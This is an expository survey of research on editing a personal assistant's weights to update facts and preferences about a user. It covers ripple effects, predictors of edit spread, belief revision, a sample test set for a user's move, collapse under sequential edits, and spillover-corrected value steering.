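> *L*_read = ‖*h*(*d*(*s*)) − *e*(*o*)‖² / ‖*e*(*o*)‖²

Here *d*(*s*) is a description such as "the home city of Dana", *h* is the edited model's activation at the end of that description, and *e*(*o*) is the original model's activation on reading "Austin" in a neutral sentence. Training reduces the distance between *h* and *e*(*o*). A second term keeps the same relation unchanged for other subjects, such as the home cities of other people. Accuracy on the hard questions rose to 71% on Qwen2.5, 62% on Llama 3 and 63% on Qwen3, which was higher than the models' accuracy with facts they knew before the edit.

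Preservation also improved, but not enough. Of the facts about other subjects that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly before an edit to the same relation, it kept 42% after fine-tuning and 66% with LEGIBLE. If facts about private people behave the same way, there would still be roughly a one-in-three chance that the model wrongly says Dana's sister moved too. The two-step results are for models that answer immediately. The problem is probably smaller in assistants that reason before they answer, because first writing "Dana lives in Austin, and Austin is on Central time" splits the hard question into two easy ones.

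### Predicting where an edit will spread

If the connections inside the model differ from the logical ones, an edit can miss a fact that depends on it and hit one that doesn't. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a way to measure those internal connections. They used gradients. The gradient of a fact is a long list of numbers, one for each weight, showing how a slight increase in that weight would change the probability of the right answer. Their measure, GradSim, compares two facts *x* and *y*:

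> GradSim(*x*, *y*) = cos(∇*P*(*a*ₓ | *q*ₓ), ∇*P*(*a*ᵧ | *q*ᵧ))

*P*(*a* | *q*) is the probability of answer *a* to question *q*, ∇ denotes the gradient, and the cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. On RippleEdits, an edit was more likely to propagate to a dependent fact when the edited fact and the dependent fact had similar gradients, with a correlation of up to 0.85.

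Gradient similarity helps explain some odd errors. After an edit making Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The statement and its negation had very similar gradients, so raising the probability of one also raised that of the other. Models also gave "Syria" as the language he speaks. In a bilingual model, gradient similarity between the two languages was close to zero, and edits made in one often failed to carry over to the other.

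*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, Findings of ACL 2026) introduces CLaRE, which predicts an edit's side effects from activations instead of gradients and so needs less compute. CLaRE runs each fact through the model up to one middle layer, records the activation at the last token of the subject's name, and takes the cosine between the activations for two facts. To test it, Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts from three datasets, sampled 1,000 pairs for each model, edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the model's output changed on the other. The rank correlations between CLaRE's scores and the measured changes were between about 0.70 and 0.92, against 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim, the only baseline. They report an average improvement of 62.2% over GradSim, and CLaRE was also 2.74 times as fast.

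The correlations are impressive, but the researchers chose pairs to cover a broad range of changes, which tends to produce higher correlations than random pairs would. They also predicted only the size of a change, not whether it was correct. A high score between Dana's city and her time zone could therefore mean that the time zone will update correctly or that it will turn into nonsense.

CLaRE also can't rank facts about a single user if they all begin with the user's name. These models process text from left to right, so the activation at a name depends only on the text up to and including it. That text is identical in "Dana lives in" and "Dana is allergic to", so CLaRE would give this pair, and any other pair of facts that begin with her name, a score of exactly 1. It might help choose which *other* people's facts to check after an edit, but ranking Dana's own facts would require putting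 the relation before her name or going back to gradients.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured distance in meaning instead of distance inside the model. They studied unlearning, in which developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Starting from 584 topics related to biological weapons, their software found neighbouring Wikipedia articles and generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions about them. They plotted the loss of accuracy against distance from the target. All eight unlearning methods did the most damage close to the target, and each method had its own curve, which was nearly the same on four base models. Such a curve could show how far an edit disturbs other facts in a user's model, but it cannot distinguish damage from propagation, because the right answers to the questions stay the same after unlearning.

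### Treating failed propagation and leakage together

Most methods aim either to spread an edit further or to contain it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, argue that the two problems are coupled because a single change to the weights causes both. Across five methods on GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of dependent facts changed correctly, and 64.7% of protected facts changed when they shouldn't have. AlphaEdit correctly changed more dependent facts than ROME (66.8% against 60.5%) but also changed more protected facts (71.2% against 65.9%). However, GLAME correctly changed the most dependent facts and also changed the fewest protected ones, so this isn't a strict trade-off.

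Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), starts by listing the facts that should change with the edit and some nearby facts that should not. In the terms of the previous section, every fact has a key *k* and the edit plans a new value *v* for it. JNO chooses the planned values together, by minimising:

> Σᵢ −log *P*(*o*ᵢ\* | *v*ᵢ) + *α* Σᵢ (1 + *d*ᵢ)‖*v*ᵢ − *Wk*ᵢ‖² + *β* Σᵢ<ⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ‖*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ‖²

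The first term rewards values that produce the new answers *o*\*. The second penalizes large changes, especially to a fact whose key resembles a protected one, and *d*ᵢ measures the closest resemblance. In the earlier example, Dana's key was (1, 1) and her sister's was (1, 0). The cosine between them is about 0.71, so the penalty on changing Dana's value would be 1.71 times as heavy as it would be with no overlap. The third term keeps the planned values of two dependent facts close together when their keys are close, since a single matrix cannot easily send similar keys to very different values. The constants *α* and *β* balance the terms. If the planned values still fail to produce the new answers, JNO does not make the edit, which happened with 3.7% of requests on Llama 3.

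These are among the newest results on RippleEdits, for 839 edits to popular subjects in Llama 3 8B. Higher is better in every column, and the last two columns measure preservation.

| Method | Edit itself | Logical generalisation | Reasoning | Aliases | Other relations | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 58.2 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 38.9 | 61.1 | 43.5 | 37.6 |
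| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

JNO is clearly ahead, but the table does not show how far one edit spreads by itself. For every method, including the older ones, the researchers also supplied the neighbouring facts and wrote the dependent ones into the model. In Dana's case, that would mean editing her time zone along with her city. This may well be the practical solution, but it requires someone to know which other facts the edit affects.

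The evidence that both problems need attention is stronger than the evidence that they need a joint solution, because the second and third terms of the formula each mostly affect one problem. Removing the second term lowered preservation scores by 16 to 19 points and propagation scores by less than 2. Removing the third lowered propagation scores by about 11 points and preservation scores by 4 to 5.

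### Whether the model treats the new fact as true

A model can also answer a two-step question correctly and then abandon the fact when someone challenges it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model "believes" an implanted fact by checking whether it uses the fact in related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact under pressure, and whether its activations resemble those for facts it learned in the ordinary way. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than any model whose weights were edited in the studies above.

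The study compared three methods on 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to an inverse-cube law of gravity. The first put the claim in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The second used AlphaEdit, with the whole story behind the claim split into single-sentence edits. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained an adapter on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the claim were true.

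One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Models that were given the claim in a prompt or trained on synthetic documents containing it generally used it in such tasks. Models edited with AlphaEdit did not use it reliably and often picked up one aspect of the claim without the rest. When the researchers told the models to answer from first principles, or had another model argue with them, the prompted models often gave up their claims, while the models trained on documents kept all but some of the most absurd ones.

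Training on synthetic documents therefore propagates an implanted fact much better than editing the weights directly, but it takes far more work. The model also tended to mention the fact in answers to unrelated questions unless the training mix included an equal quantity of ordinary web text and each synthetic document began with a marker.

Dana may not want such a deep belief either. The prompted models gave up the claim they were given because they had good evidence that cakes bake at 350°F. A model has no comparable evidence that Dana doesn't live in Austin, unless an earlier edit trained it to believe she lives in Seattle. Some of the document-trained models defended their claim by citing details from the invented documents. If Dana moves again and mentions it in conversation, she will want the assistant to accept the news.

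Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, found that an edited model can contradict itself within a single answer. A model edited to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome may say "Rome" and then, a sentence later, correct itself to Paris. On Llama 3.1, this happened in 4% to 29% of answers to direct questions, depending on the editing method. When a second question mentioned both cities and asked for details, the combined failure rate reached 47% for the worst method and nearly 30% for AlphaEdit.

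Self-contradiction fell to near zero in the edited models when the researchers explained the change with a short story in which a diplomatic agreement led to the tower's removal to Rome. In an unedited Qwen2.5 forced to begin its answer with the new fact, the story reduced the rate from 95.6% to 6.6%. The 95.6% is less alarming than it looks, since a model that has never learned a false claim should correct it. Still, the result suggests writing "Dana moved from Seattle to Austin in June" into a model instead of "Dana's home city is Austin", because the longer sentence accounts for both the old fact and the new one.

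### When the right consequences are undefined

All of these tests require someone to know what should follow from an edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that often nobody knows this. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and the edit doesn't determine which. More ordinary edits have the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he or she might live in many other places.

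Philosophers and logicians study this as belief revision. The classic theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that follow the rules of logic. When a new sentence contradicts the set, the person accepts it and gives up as little as possible to restore consistency.

The principle of minimal change doesn't fully determine how the assistant should update its beliefs about Dana. Suppose it believes that she lives in Seattle, has only one home, and cycles to work, and then learns that she lives in Austin. It can restore consistency by dropping the belief that she lives in Seattle or by concluding that she has two homes. The principle favours keeping the more informative belief, but Hase and colleagues note that philosophers have no single accepted standard for deciding which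 one that is. The belief that she cycles to work doesn't contradict her living in Austin, so the principle gives no reason to drop it, even though her old route is 2,000 miles away.

*From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, lists two more limits of AGM. The theory always accepts new information, which works better when a user states her address than when she says she is gifted. It also doesn't constrain how one revision should depend on earlier ones. If Dana moves back to Seattle next year, the theory doesn't determine whether the assistant should again believe that she cycles.

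Bayesian theories replace belief and disbelief with probabilities, so the assistant's confidence that Dana cycles might fall from 95% to 30%. It is hard to know whether 30% is right. Hase and colleagues point out that people asked to label such probabilities often disagree for good reasons, and that the right number depends on background beliefs that editing studies do not check.

The researchers responded by building a small artificial world in which the right probabilities are known. They generated sentences about people and places in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where someone studied affects their probable occupation. They trained an 83-million-parameter model on these sentences and calculated how an ideal Bayesian reasoner would respond to each edit. The edited model gave the new fact every time, but when the edit should also have changed the most likely answer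 to a dependent question, it gave the right answer 1% of the time. The model was tiny and the researchers used only one editing method, so the exact figure means little for current assistants. The experiment does show that researchers can score uncertain consequences precisely, at least in an artificial world.

Other researchers supply the missing context along with the edit. Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which each false claim was true, partly to settle questions such as whether a new law of gravity would change the length of the year. Li and colleagues' causal stories do something similar for a single change. *EchoEdit*, by Shi, Huang and colleagues, has a language model write rules for what should change and applies them to a graph of facts outside the weights. In one example, correcting a person's birthplace leads the system to rewrite his nationality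 and citizenship too. That is often right, but people also acquire citizenship in other ways, so such a rule can hide the uncertainty without resolving it.

A personal model can do better than any of these by asking the user. Whether Dana cycles to work is a question about the real world, and she knows the answer, so the objection from Hase and colleagues is much weaker here. A test therefore has to give the model credit for asking.

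### A test set for Dana's move

No published benchmark appears to measure the ripple effects of weight edits about a user. UPQA measures whether a model can recall and apply a preference. PersonaEdit predicts survey answers, and Huang, Chen and Yen say that their evaluation does not capture changes in a user's preferences over time. The closest design may be one that Shi borrowed from earlier work. It tests two-step questions by linking fictional people to real entities and leaving the second step to the model's general knowledge, but it is not meant to test the whole range of consequences.

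A small set for Dana could look like this:

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Must change** | | |
| Which city do I live in? | Seattle | Austin |
| What time zone am I in? | Pacific | Central |
| When it's 9 a.m. for me, what time is it in New York? | Noon | 10 a.m. |
| Is my city a state capital? | No | Yes |
| Do my sister and I live in the same city? | Yes | No |
| **Must stay** | | |
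| Where does my sister live? | Seattle | Seattle |
| Where did I start writing my novel? | Seattle | Seattle |
| Where is the Space Needle? | Seattle | Seattle |
| Which country do I live in? | United States | United States |
| **Becomes uncertain** | | |
| Do I cycle to work? | Yes | Unknown |
| Who is my dentist? | Dr Lee, in Seattle | Unknown |
| Do I go to the Thursday writing group? | Yes | Unknown |

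Only the first question has "Austin" as its new answer. "What is the capital of my state?" would be a poor addition, because a model that had merely started saying "Austin" too often would get it right.

The tester first has to put the other facts about Dana into the model, which cannot have learned them in training as it did the facts about Prince. She then asks every question before the edit and discards those the model gets wrong. She should also check the general knowledge by asking which time zone Austin is in. If the model doesn't know, its failure on Dana's time zone is not evidence about the edit. She also runs the same questions on an unedited copy with the move described in the prompt. If that copy succeeds where the edited one fails, the model can do the reasoning and the problem is how the edit stored the fact.

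For the last group, "I don't know" counts as correct, and so does "You used to cycle in Seattle. Do you still?" The tester should keep the three scores separate, as a few imaginary models show:

| Behaviour after the edit | Change (of 5) | Stay (of 4) | Uncertain (of 3) | Total (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers exactly as before | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Gives the new city but never uses it | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
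| Says "Austin" whenever the answer is a city | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gives the new city and "I don't know" to all else | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Follows every consequence but never doubts an old entry | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

A model that ignored the edit and one that forgot nearly everything about Dana both get 4 out of 12. The last model gets a high score of 9, but it would keep recommending bike routes to an office she may have left. An edit is local only if it gets full marks in all three groups. The tester should also report edits that failed on the first question, so that a method can't improve its scores by making only the easy edits.

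With data from enough real movers, she could replace "unknown" with a probability. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people who cycled to work before such a move still do so afterwards. A standard measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the person still cycles and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Across those people, a model that always assigned 30% would average 0.21, one that always assigned 50% would average 0.25, and one that still assigned 100% would average 0.70.

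Expanding this test from one user and one move into a benchmark would require many invented users and some edits that differ only in their consequences. If Dana moves from Seattle to Portland, Oregon, for example, the edit must change her city without changing her time zone.

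## Checking for damage as weight edits accumulate

A user who corrects her record twice a week will have made more than 500 edits in five years. Each edit could pass a test like the one for Dana's move and still make the next edit slightly less likely to work. Weight-editing methods have done much worse at sequential editing, in which each edit is made on top of earlier ones, than at single edits.

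### How small changes add up

ROME and its successors write every fact into the same few matrices. After *n* edits, an edited matrix is *W* + *Δ*₁ + *Δ*₂ + … + *Δ*ₙ. Each new edit changes the matrix's output for every key that overlaps with the key of the edited fact, including the keys of facts from earlier edits.

The earlier two-number example, in which Seattle is (1, 0) and Austin is (0, 1), shows this interference. With the simplified ROME formula, moving Dana to Austin left her sister halfway there. Suppose the company notices and repairs the sister's entry, then finds that it has to repair Dana's, and so on:

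| Edit | Dana, key (1, 1) | Sister, key (1, 0) | Someone else, key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Move Dana to Austin | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| 2. Return sister to Seattle | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| 3. Move Dana to Austin again | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (−0.75, 0.75) |
| 4. Return sister to Seattle again | (0.25, 0.75) | (1, 0) | (−0.75, 0.75) |

Each repair undoes part of the one before. The errors shrink each round, so these two answers would eventually settle. But the third person, whom nobody is checking, started at (0, 0) and moves further from that point each time the company repairs Dana's entry.

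Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, measured how much ROME edits changed the weights of GPT-2 XL. After one edit, 20% of the weights in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their original size. After 15 edits, 73% had changed by that much, and the total change was seven times as large. Training fits a model's layers to one another, so if one layer changes enough, the later layers can no longer use its output.

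### The collapses of 2024

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) used ROME to insert 1,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J one after another, and repeated the experiment with other samples. At first the model learned nearly every new statement, but it slowly forgot earlier ones and did a little worse on ordinary language tasks. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits depending on the sample, it suddenly forgot almost all the earlier edits, failed the language tasks and stopped learning new facts. With MEMIT, the model lasted for about 1,400 edits and forgot roughly a third as many facts as with ROME. Each statement in a sample was about a different subject, whereas nearly all of Dana's edits are about Dana.

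A single edit caused the final break. When Gupta and colleagues applied the same edit to a fresh copy of the model, it ruined that copy too. Such "disabling edits" changed the matrix about 400 times as much as normal ones.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, looked for single edits that make a model collapse by applying each CounterFact statement to a fresh copy of the model. They counted a collapse when perplexity on ordinary text exceeded 1,000, meaning that the model was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among more than 1,000 equally likely ones. The editing method ROME caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B, well under 1% of the statements. In the first two models, the statements that caused collapses usually had a single common word as their subject, placed at the start of the prompt. In Llama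 2, the subject was often a name ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr."

They then made 107 edits in a row. With the statements that had caused collapses, nearly every method ruined the model in fewer than 60 edits. With ordinary statements, ROME left Llama 2 almost unchanged, which suggests that a few bad edits caused most of the damage. Some of these bad edits did not show up in the usual preservation score. One edit got a perfect score on unrelated questions but raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 68 to 6,275.

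*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced the most sudden collapses to the original code, which was inconsistent about whether it computed a subject's key with random text in front of it. With a corrected version, r-ROME, GPT-J went through 5,000 sequential edits without collapsing. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) adds that consistent keys keep the model stable, but the edits that used to cause collapse can then fail to take effect. Putting random text before the question brought success on those edits back to 100%, though they worked on only 17% of rewordings in GPT-2 XL and 33% in GPT-J. An assistant's prompt normally begins with the company's instructions, so edits should rarely fail in practice for lack of preceding text.

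Gu and colleagues tried to slow the gradual decline instead. Their method, RECT, keeps only the 40% of each update with the largest relative changes to the weights and sets the rest to zero. It retained over 94% of the editing performance and protected most general abilities, but they left open whether it would work for larger numbers of edits.

### How lenient tests hid the problem

Even single edits work less well than most papers reported. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. They edited Llama 2 7B to correct its wrong answers, one at a time, and then let it answer as it would for a user. The average success rate across six editing methods was 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

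The usual tests are lenient in four ways. They use the question in exactly the form used for the edit, with no other instructions. They use "teacher forcing", which means feeding the model the correct answer as it goes along. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the tester supplies "Horacio" before checking for "Coppola", even if the model would have written something else. The tests also cut off the output at the length of the right answer and give credit for partly correct answers.

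The cut-off mattered most. These are the success rates on Llama 3 8B for 3,000 of the questions:

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four lenient conditions | 100% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Model writes its own answer, cut at the right length | 100% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Model also decides when to stop | 20.2% | 47.8% | 30.1% |
| Same, with task instructions in the prompt | 52.8% | 55.6% | 0% |

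Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". FT-M, the fine-tuning method in the table, also had the best scores on UPQA, the test of user preferences. UPQA relies mainly on string matching, which could miss this fault if it accepts any answer that contains the right words.

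The results were far worse after 1,000 sequential edits. Across all the methods and three models, the average success rate under realistic conditions was 9.3%. FT-M reached 40.5%, while the others averaged under 3%, but FT-M preserved only 0.4% to 20% of the answers to unrelated questions. GRACE, which leaves the original weights alone, preserved all of those answers but learned about 2% of the new facts. These experiments used the corrected version of ROME, so the repair that kept GPT-J stable did not make the method usable on newer models.

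In a smaller experiment, the researchers used MEMIT to make 100 edits to Llama 3 in five batches of 20, retesting all earlier batches after each new one. Success on the first batch started high and fell sharply, and each new batch was less successful than the one before. MEMIT did best when it inserted all the facts in one batch, but no method they tried with different batch sizes reached 30% after 1,000 edits.

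### Newer methods, and drift between the test questions

Any list of test questions covers only a small part of what a model knows. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, look for changes in the gaps. Their test, EVK-Bench, starts from a prompt such as "Dana lives in" and converts each token into its embedding, the list of numbers that the model uses as input. It then adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. The result is a point near the original sentence that needn't match any real sentence. The researchers feed the same noisy input to the model before and after editing and compare its final internal states:

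> ES = cos(*h*_before, *h*_after)

ES stands for embedding stability. A score of 100% means the direction of the internal state has not changed. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B after 1,000 CounterFact edits. ROME made the edits one at a time, and the other methods made them in batches of 100.

| Method | Edits that succeed | Rewordings | Similar subjects preserved | Embedding stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
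| Unedited model | 6.7 | 10.0 | 90.0 | 100 |
| ROME | 75.1 | 70.6 | 45.2 | 52.1 |
| MEMIT | 94.3 | 90.3 | 70.1 | 83.7 |
| RECT | 94.4 | 90.3 | 70.7 | 83.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.6 | 91.8 | 77.2 | 83.3 |
| EVK-Edit | 98.8 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 84.4 |

The newer methods clearly hold up better than ROME over long sequences of edits. EVK-Edit, Liu and colleagues' own method, adds a penalty to AlphaEdit for changing the model's predictions on noisy inputs. It improved preservation by nearly three points but embedding stability by only about one.

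CounterFact's measure of success is lenient, because it counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. A model that had lost all knowledge of both could score around 50%. On zsRE, a question-answering dataset with a stricter measure, ROME's success rate on the same model was 1.5% and AlphaEdit's was 93.7%. A model that reliably recalls edited facts may still fail to work out their consequences, as MQuAKE showed with multi-step questions.

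Embedding stability can be measured without writing questions or knowing the right answers. For the same reason, it can't distinguish harm from propagation. Dana's move should change the model's internal state for prompts about her time zone, and that would lower the score. It is also unclear how low the score has to be before a user would notice. The score is most useful for comparing two ways of making the same edit, or for spotting a batch that causes much more drift than earlier ones.

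### Why the user is a difficult subject to edit

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, studied which facts an edit damages. They trained small GPT-2-style models on artificial facts about 200 entities, so that they knew everything each model had learned, and edited the facts with ROME. The models retained more than 99% of facts with the same relation but a different subject, but only 17% to 57% of facts about the edited subject, depending on the model and the dataset.

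Edits to well-connected subjects caused the widest damage. In a dataset where a few entities had many connections and most had few, as in real life, an edited entity's number of connections correlated with the resulting loss of accuracy at 0.82 to 0.94. Among facts about the same subject, those with a relation similar to the edited one were more likely to change.

Dana is the most connected entity in her own personal model, so she is close to the worst case. An edit to her home city would most endanger similar facts about her, such as the city where she works or grew up. The percentages come from tiny models and three-token sentences, so they may not apply to a real assistant. Some methods can also damage facts about other people, as Shi's experiments with fine-tuning showed.

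### The check on preference edits

Huang and colleagues tested whether their preference edits harmed the model in general. They used two tests of knowledge (BoolQ and NaturalQuestions), the mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a test of whether one sentence follows from another (NLI). The scores are averages over five edits to Llama 3 8B:

| Method | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
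| Unedited | 99.40 | 84.80 | 62.00 | 39.60 |
| ROME | 99.60 | 85.00 | 61.53 | 39.73 |
| FT-M | 99.47 | 85.20 | 62.13 | 39.47 |
| LoRA | 99.47 | 84.07 | 61.40 | 38.40 |

Scores barely changed, and the largest drop on OLMo2 7B was 1.3 points. This is good evidence that a typical preference edit doesn't seriously damage the model, but weak evidence about the effect of hundreds of edits. ROME's drop of 0.47 points on GSM8K is smaller than the variation between edits, so the true effect could be zero. It could also be half a point per edit, and if losses accumulated at that rate, a hundred edits would lower the score by about 50 points.

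Five edits are also too few to detect rare edits that disable the model. If one edit in 250 were disabling, a sample of five would include one only 2% of the time, but a user who made 300 edits would have a 70% chance of making at least one. The NLI test adds little, because even the unedited model scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing on true-or-false questions.

None of the four tests includes a question about the user, which is the bigger gap for a personal model. An edit to what the model believes about Dana's hobby could erase its knowledge of her shellfish allergy without affecting any of these scores.

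### Fine-tuning, new base models and reversal

Companies also change models for reasons unrelated to any one user, and those changes can weaken the user's edits. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, edited several models and then fine-tuned them on 170,000 commonsense reasoning examples. The effect on the edits varied widely. For 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 on zsRE facts, the success rate fell from 93% before fine-tuning to 50% after fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter and 24% after full fine-tuning. The success rate of MEMIT edits to GPT-J fell from 99% to 85% with LoRA and hardly at all with full fine-tuning. Edits could weaken even when fine-tuning left the edited layers unchanged. In one such test on Llama 2, the success rate fell from 100% to 60%.

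When fine-tuning erases an edit, the model doesn't always return to its old answer. One edit replaced Paris with Philadelphia as the city where the engraver Laurent Cars worked, and after fine-tuning the model said London. Dana's model could likewise place her in a city where she has never lived. Fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to undo an edit. Purpose-built reversal methods are also unreliable when the original weights are unavailable and other edits have to stay.

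The edits affected the fine-tuning too. In 122 of 144 comparisons, an edited model did worse on the eight reasoning tasks than an unedited one with the same fine-tuning. In the worst case, 100 edits to Llama 2 lowered the average score from 80% to 36%.

Replacing the base model is a more drastic change because the company can't simply transfer the user's updates to the new model. An update is a set of numbers to add to one particular matrix, and a different model has different matrices and computes different keys. The company has to apply the user's edits again from a readable list, so anyone who stores a user's facts in weights also needs to store them as text.

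### What to check, and when

| Stage | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | Save the weights and a dated list of edits. Record the model's answers about the user, its perplexity on about 50 ordinary sentences and its scores on a few general tests. | The model already gets facts about the user wrong, or the planned update is many times larger than usual. |
| After each edit | Ask for the new fact in several wordings and let the model finish its answer. Ask about its consequences and about the user's most similar facts. Measure perplexity again. | The model rambles after the right answer, a protected fact changes, or perplexity jumps. |
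| After every batch of about 20 | Repeat every earlier edit's questions, all the questions about the user and the general tests. Measure embedding stability and the total change in the weights. | The oldest edits start to fail, new edits take hold less often, or drift grows faster than before. |

The company should repeat the whole batch check after any fine-tuning or change of base model. CLaRE's predictions could help the company choose which other people's facts to include in the check.

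The perplexity alarm has to be set far below 1,000, the threshold Yang and colleagues used to identify a collapse. In their experiment with 107 ordinary edits, MEMIT raised Llama 2's perplexity only from 37 to 100, but the model's score on Natural Questions fell from 18.6% to 1.2%.

If a single edit fails, the company can restore the weights it saved just before that edit. If a batch check shows gradual decline, further repairs may make things worse, as they did for the third person in the small example. It is probably safer to return to the original model and insert the current facts together, since MEMIT worked best that way. Many of Dana's 500 edits will have replaced earlier ones, so the list of facts to insert should be much shorter than her full history. It should still include past facts she may ask about, such as the years she lived in Seattle.

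## Changing a preference or value without shifting others

A weight edit can target Dana's home city because it is the answer to one question. Her request for encouraging instead of blunt feedback is harder to target, because ROME and its successors need a subject, a relation and an object, and a value such as putting kindness before candour has no single subject. The value affects many different answers, so completing any one sentence could not show that the model holds it.

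Developers change a model's values with methods that affect many answers at once, such as putting an instruction in the prompt, adding a steering vector to the activations, or fine-tuning the model on examples of the behaviour they want. Because these methods affect so many answers, they are also likely to cause spillover, meaning unintended changes in other traits or values.

### Schwartz's circle of values

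The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), have compatible motives. Values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to conflict. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) turn the circle into testable numerical predictions. They place 20 values 18 degrees apart and use the cosine of the angle between two values as their expected similarity, which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

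The circle is a weaker guide here than geography is for Dana's move. Everyone who lives in Austin is on Central time, but the circle describes which values tend to go together across many people, and Dana may be an exception.

### How steering one value moves another

To make a steering vector for a value, researchers often run a model on many questions twice, once with a prompt that asks it to emphasise the value and once with a neutral prompt. The average difference between the two sets of activations is the vector. Steering several values at once changes the activations *h* at one layer to:

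> *h′* = *h* + *α*₁*d*₁ + *α*₂*d*₂ + … + *α*ₖ*d*ₖ

Each *d* is the vector for one value, scaled to length 1, and each *α* sets how strongly to add it.

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, derive the spillover from the overlaps between these vectors. The overlap of two vectors is their dot product, which for vectors of length 1 equals the cosine of the angle between them. The Gram matrix *G* lists the overlap of every pair, so its entry for values *i* and *j* is *G*ᵢⱼ = *d*ᵢᵀ*d*ⱼ. To find how far steering moves the model along value *i*, take the dot product of *d*ᵢ with everything the software added:

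> movement along value *i* = *G*ᵢ₁*α*₁ + *G*ᵢ₂*α*₂ + … + *G*ᵢₖ*α*ₖ

Let *w* be the list of movements the user wants. Plain steering uses *w* itself as the list of strengths, so the actual movements are *Gw*. Pan and colleagues use *G*⁻¹*w* instead, so the movements are *GG*⁻¹*w*, which equals *w*.

Suppose Dana's assistant has one vector for encouragement and another for agreeing with the user, with an overlap of 0.7, so *G* has rows (1, 0.7) and (0.7, 1). Dana wants more encouragement and no change in agreement, so *w* is (1, 0). Plain steering adds only the encouragement vector, which also moves the model by 0.7 along agreement. The corrected strengths are (1.96, −1.37), so the software adds nearly twice as much of the encouragement vector and subtracts some of the agreement vector. The model then moves 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1 along encouragement and 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0 along agreement,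 allowing for rounding.

| Movements wanted | Method | Strengths | Encouragement moves by | Agreement moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Plain | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.7 |
| (1, 0) | Corrected | (1.96, −1.37) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Plain | (1, 1) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| (1, 1) | Corrected | (0.59, 0.59) | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows that the correction can also move two related values together, if that is what the user wants.

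With the correction, the combined vector for Dana's request is 1.4 times as long as the plain one, and it would be 1.9 times as long if the overlap were 0.85. Strong steering can garble a model's text, and a company that caps the total change to prevent this would have to accept a weaker push towards encouragement.

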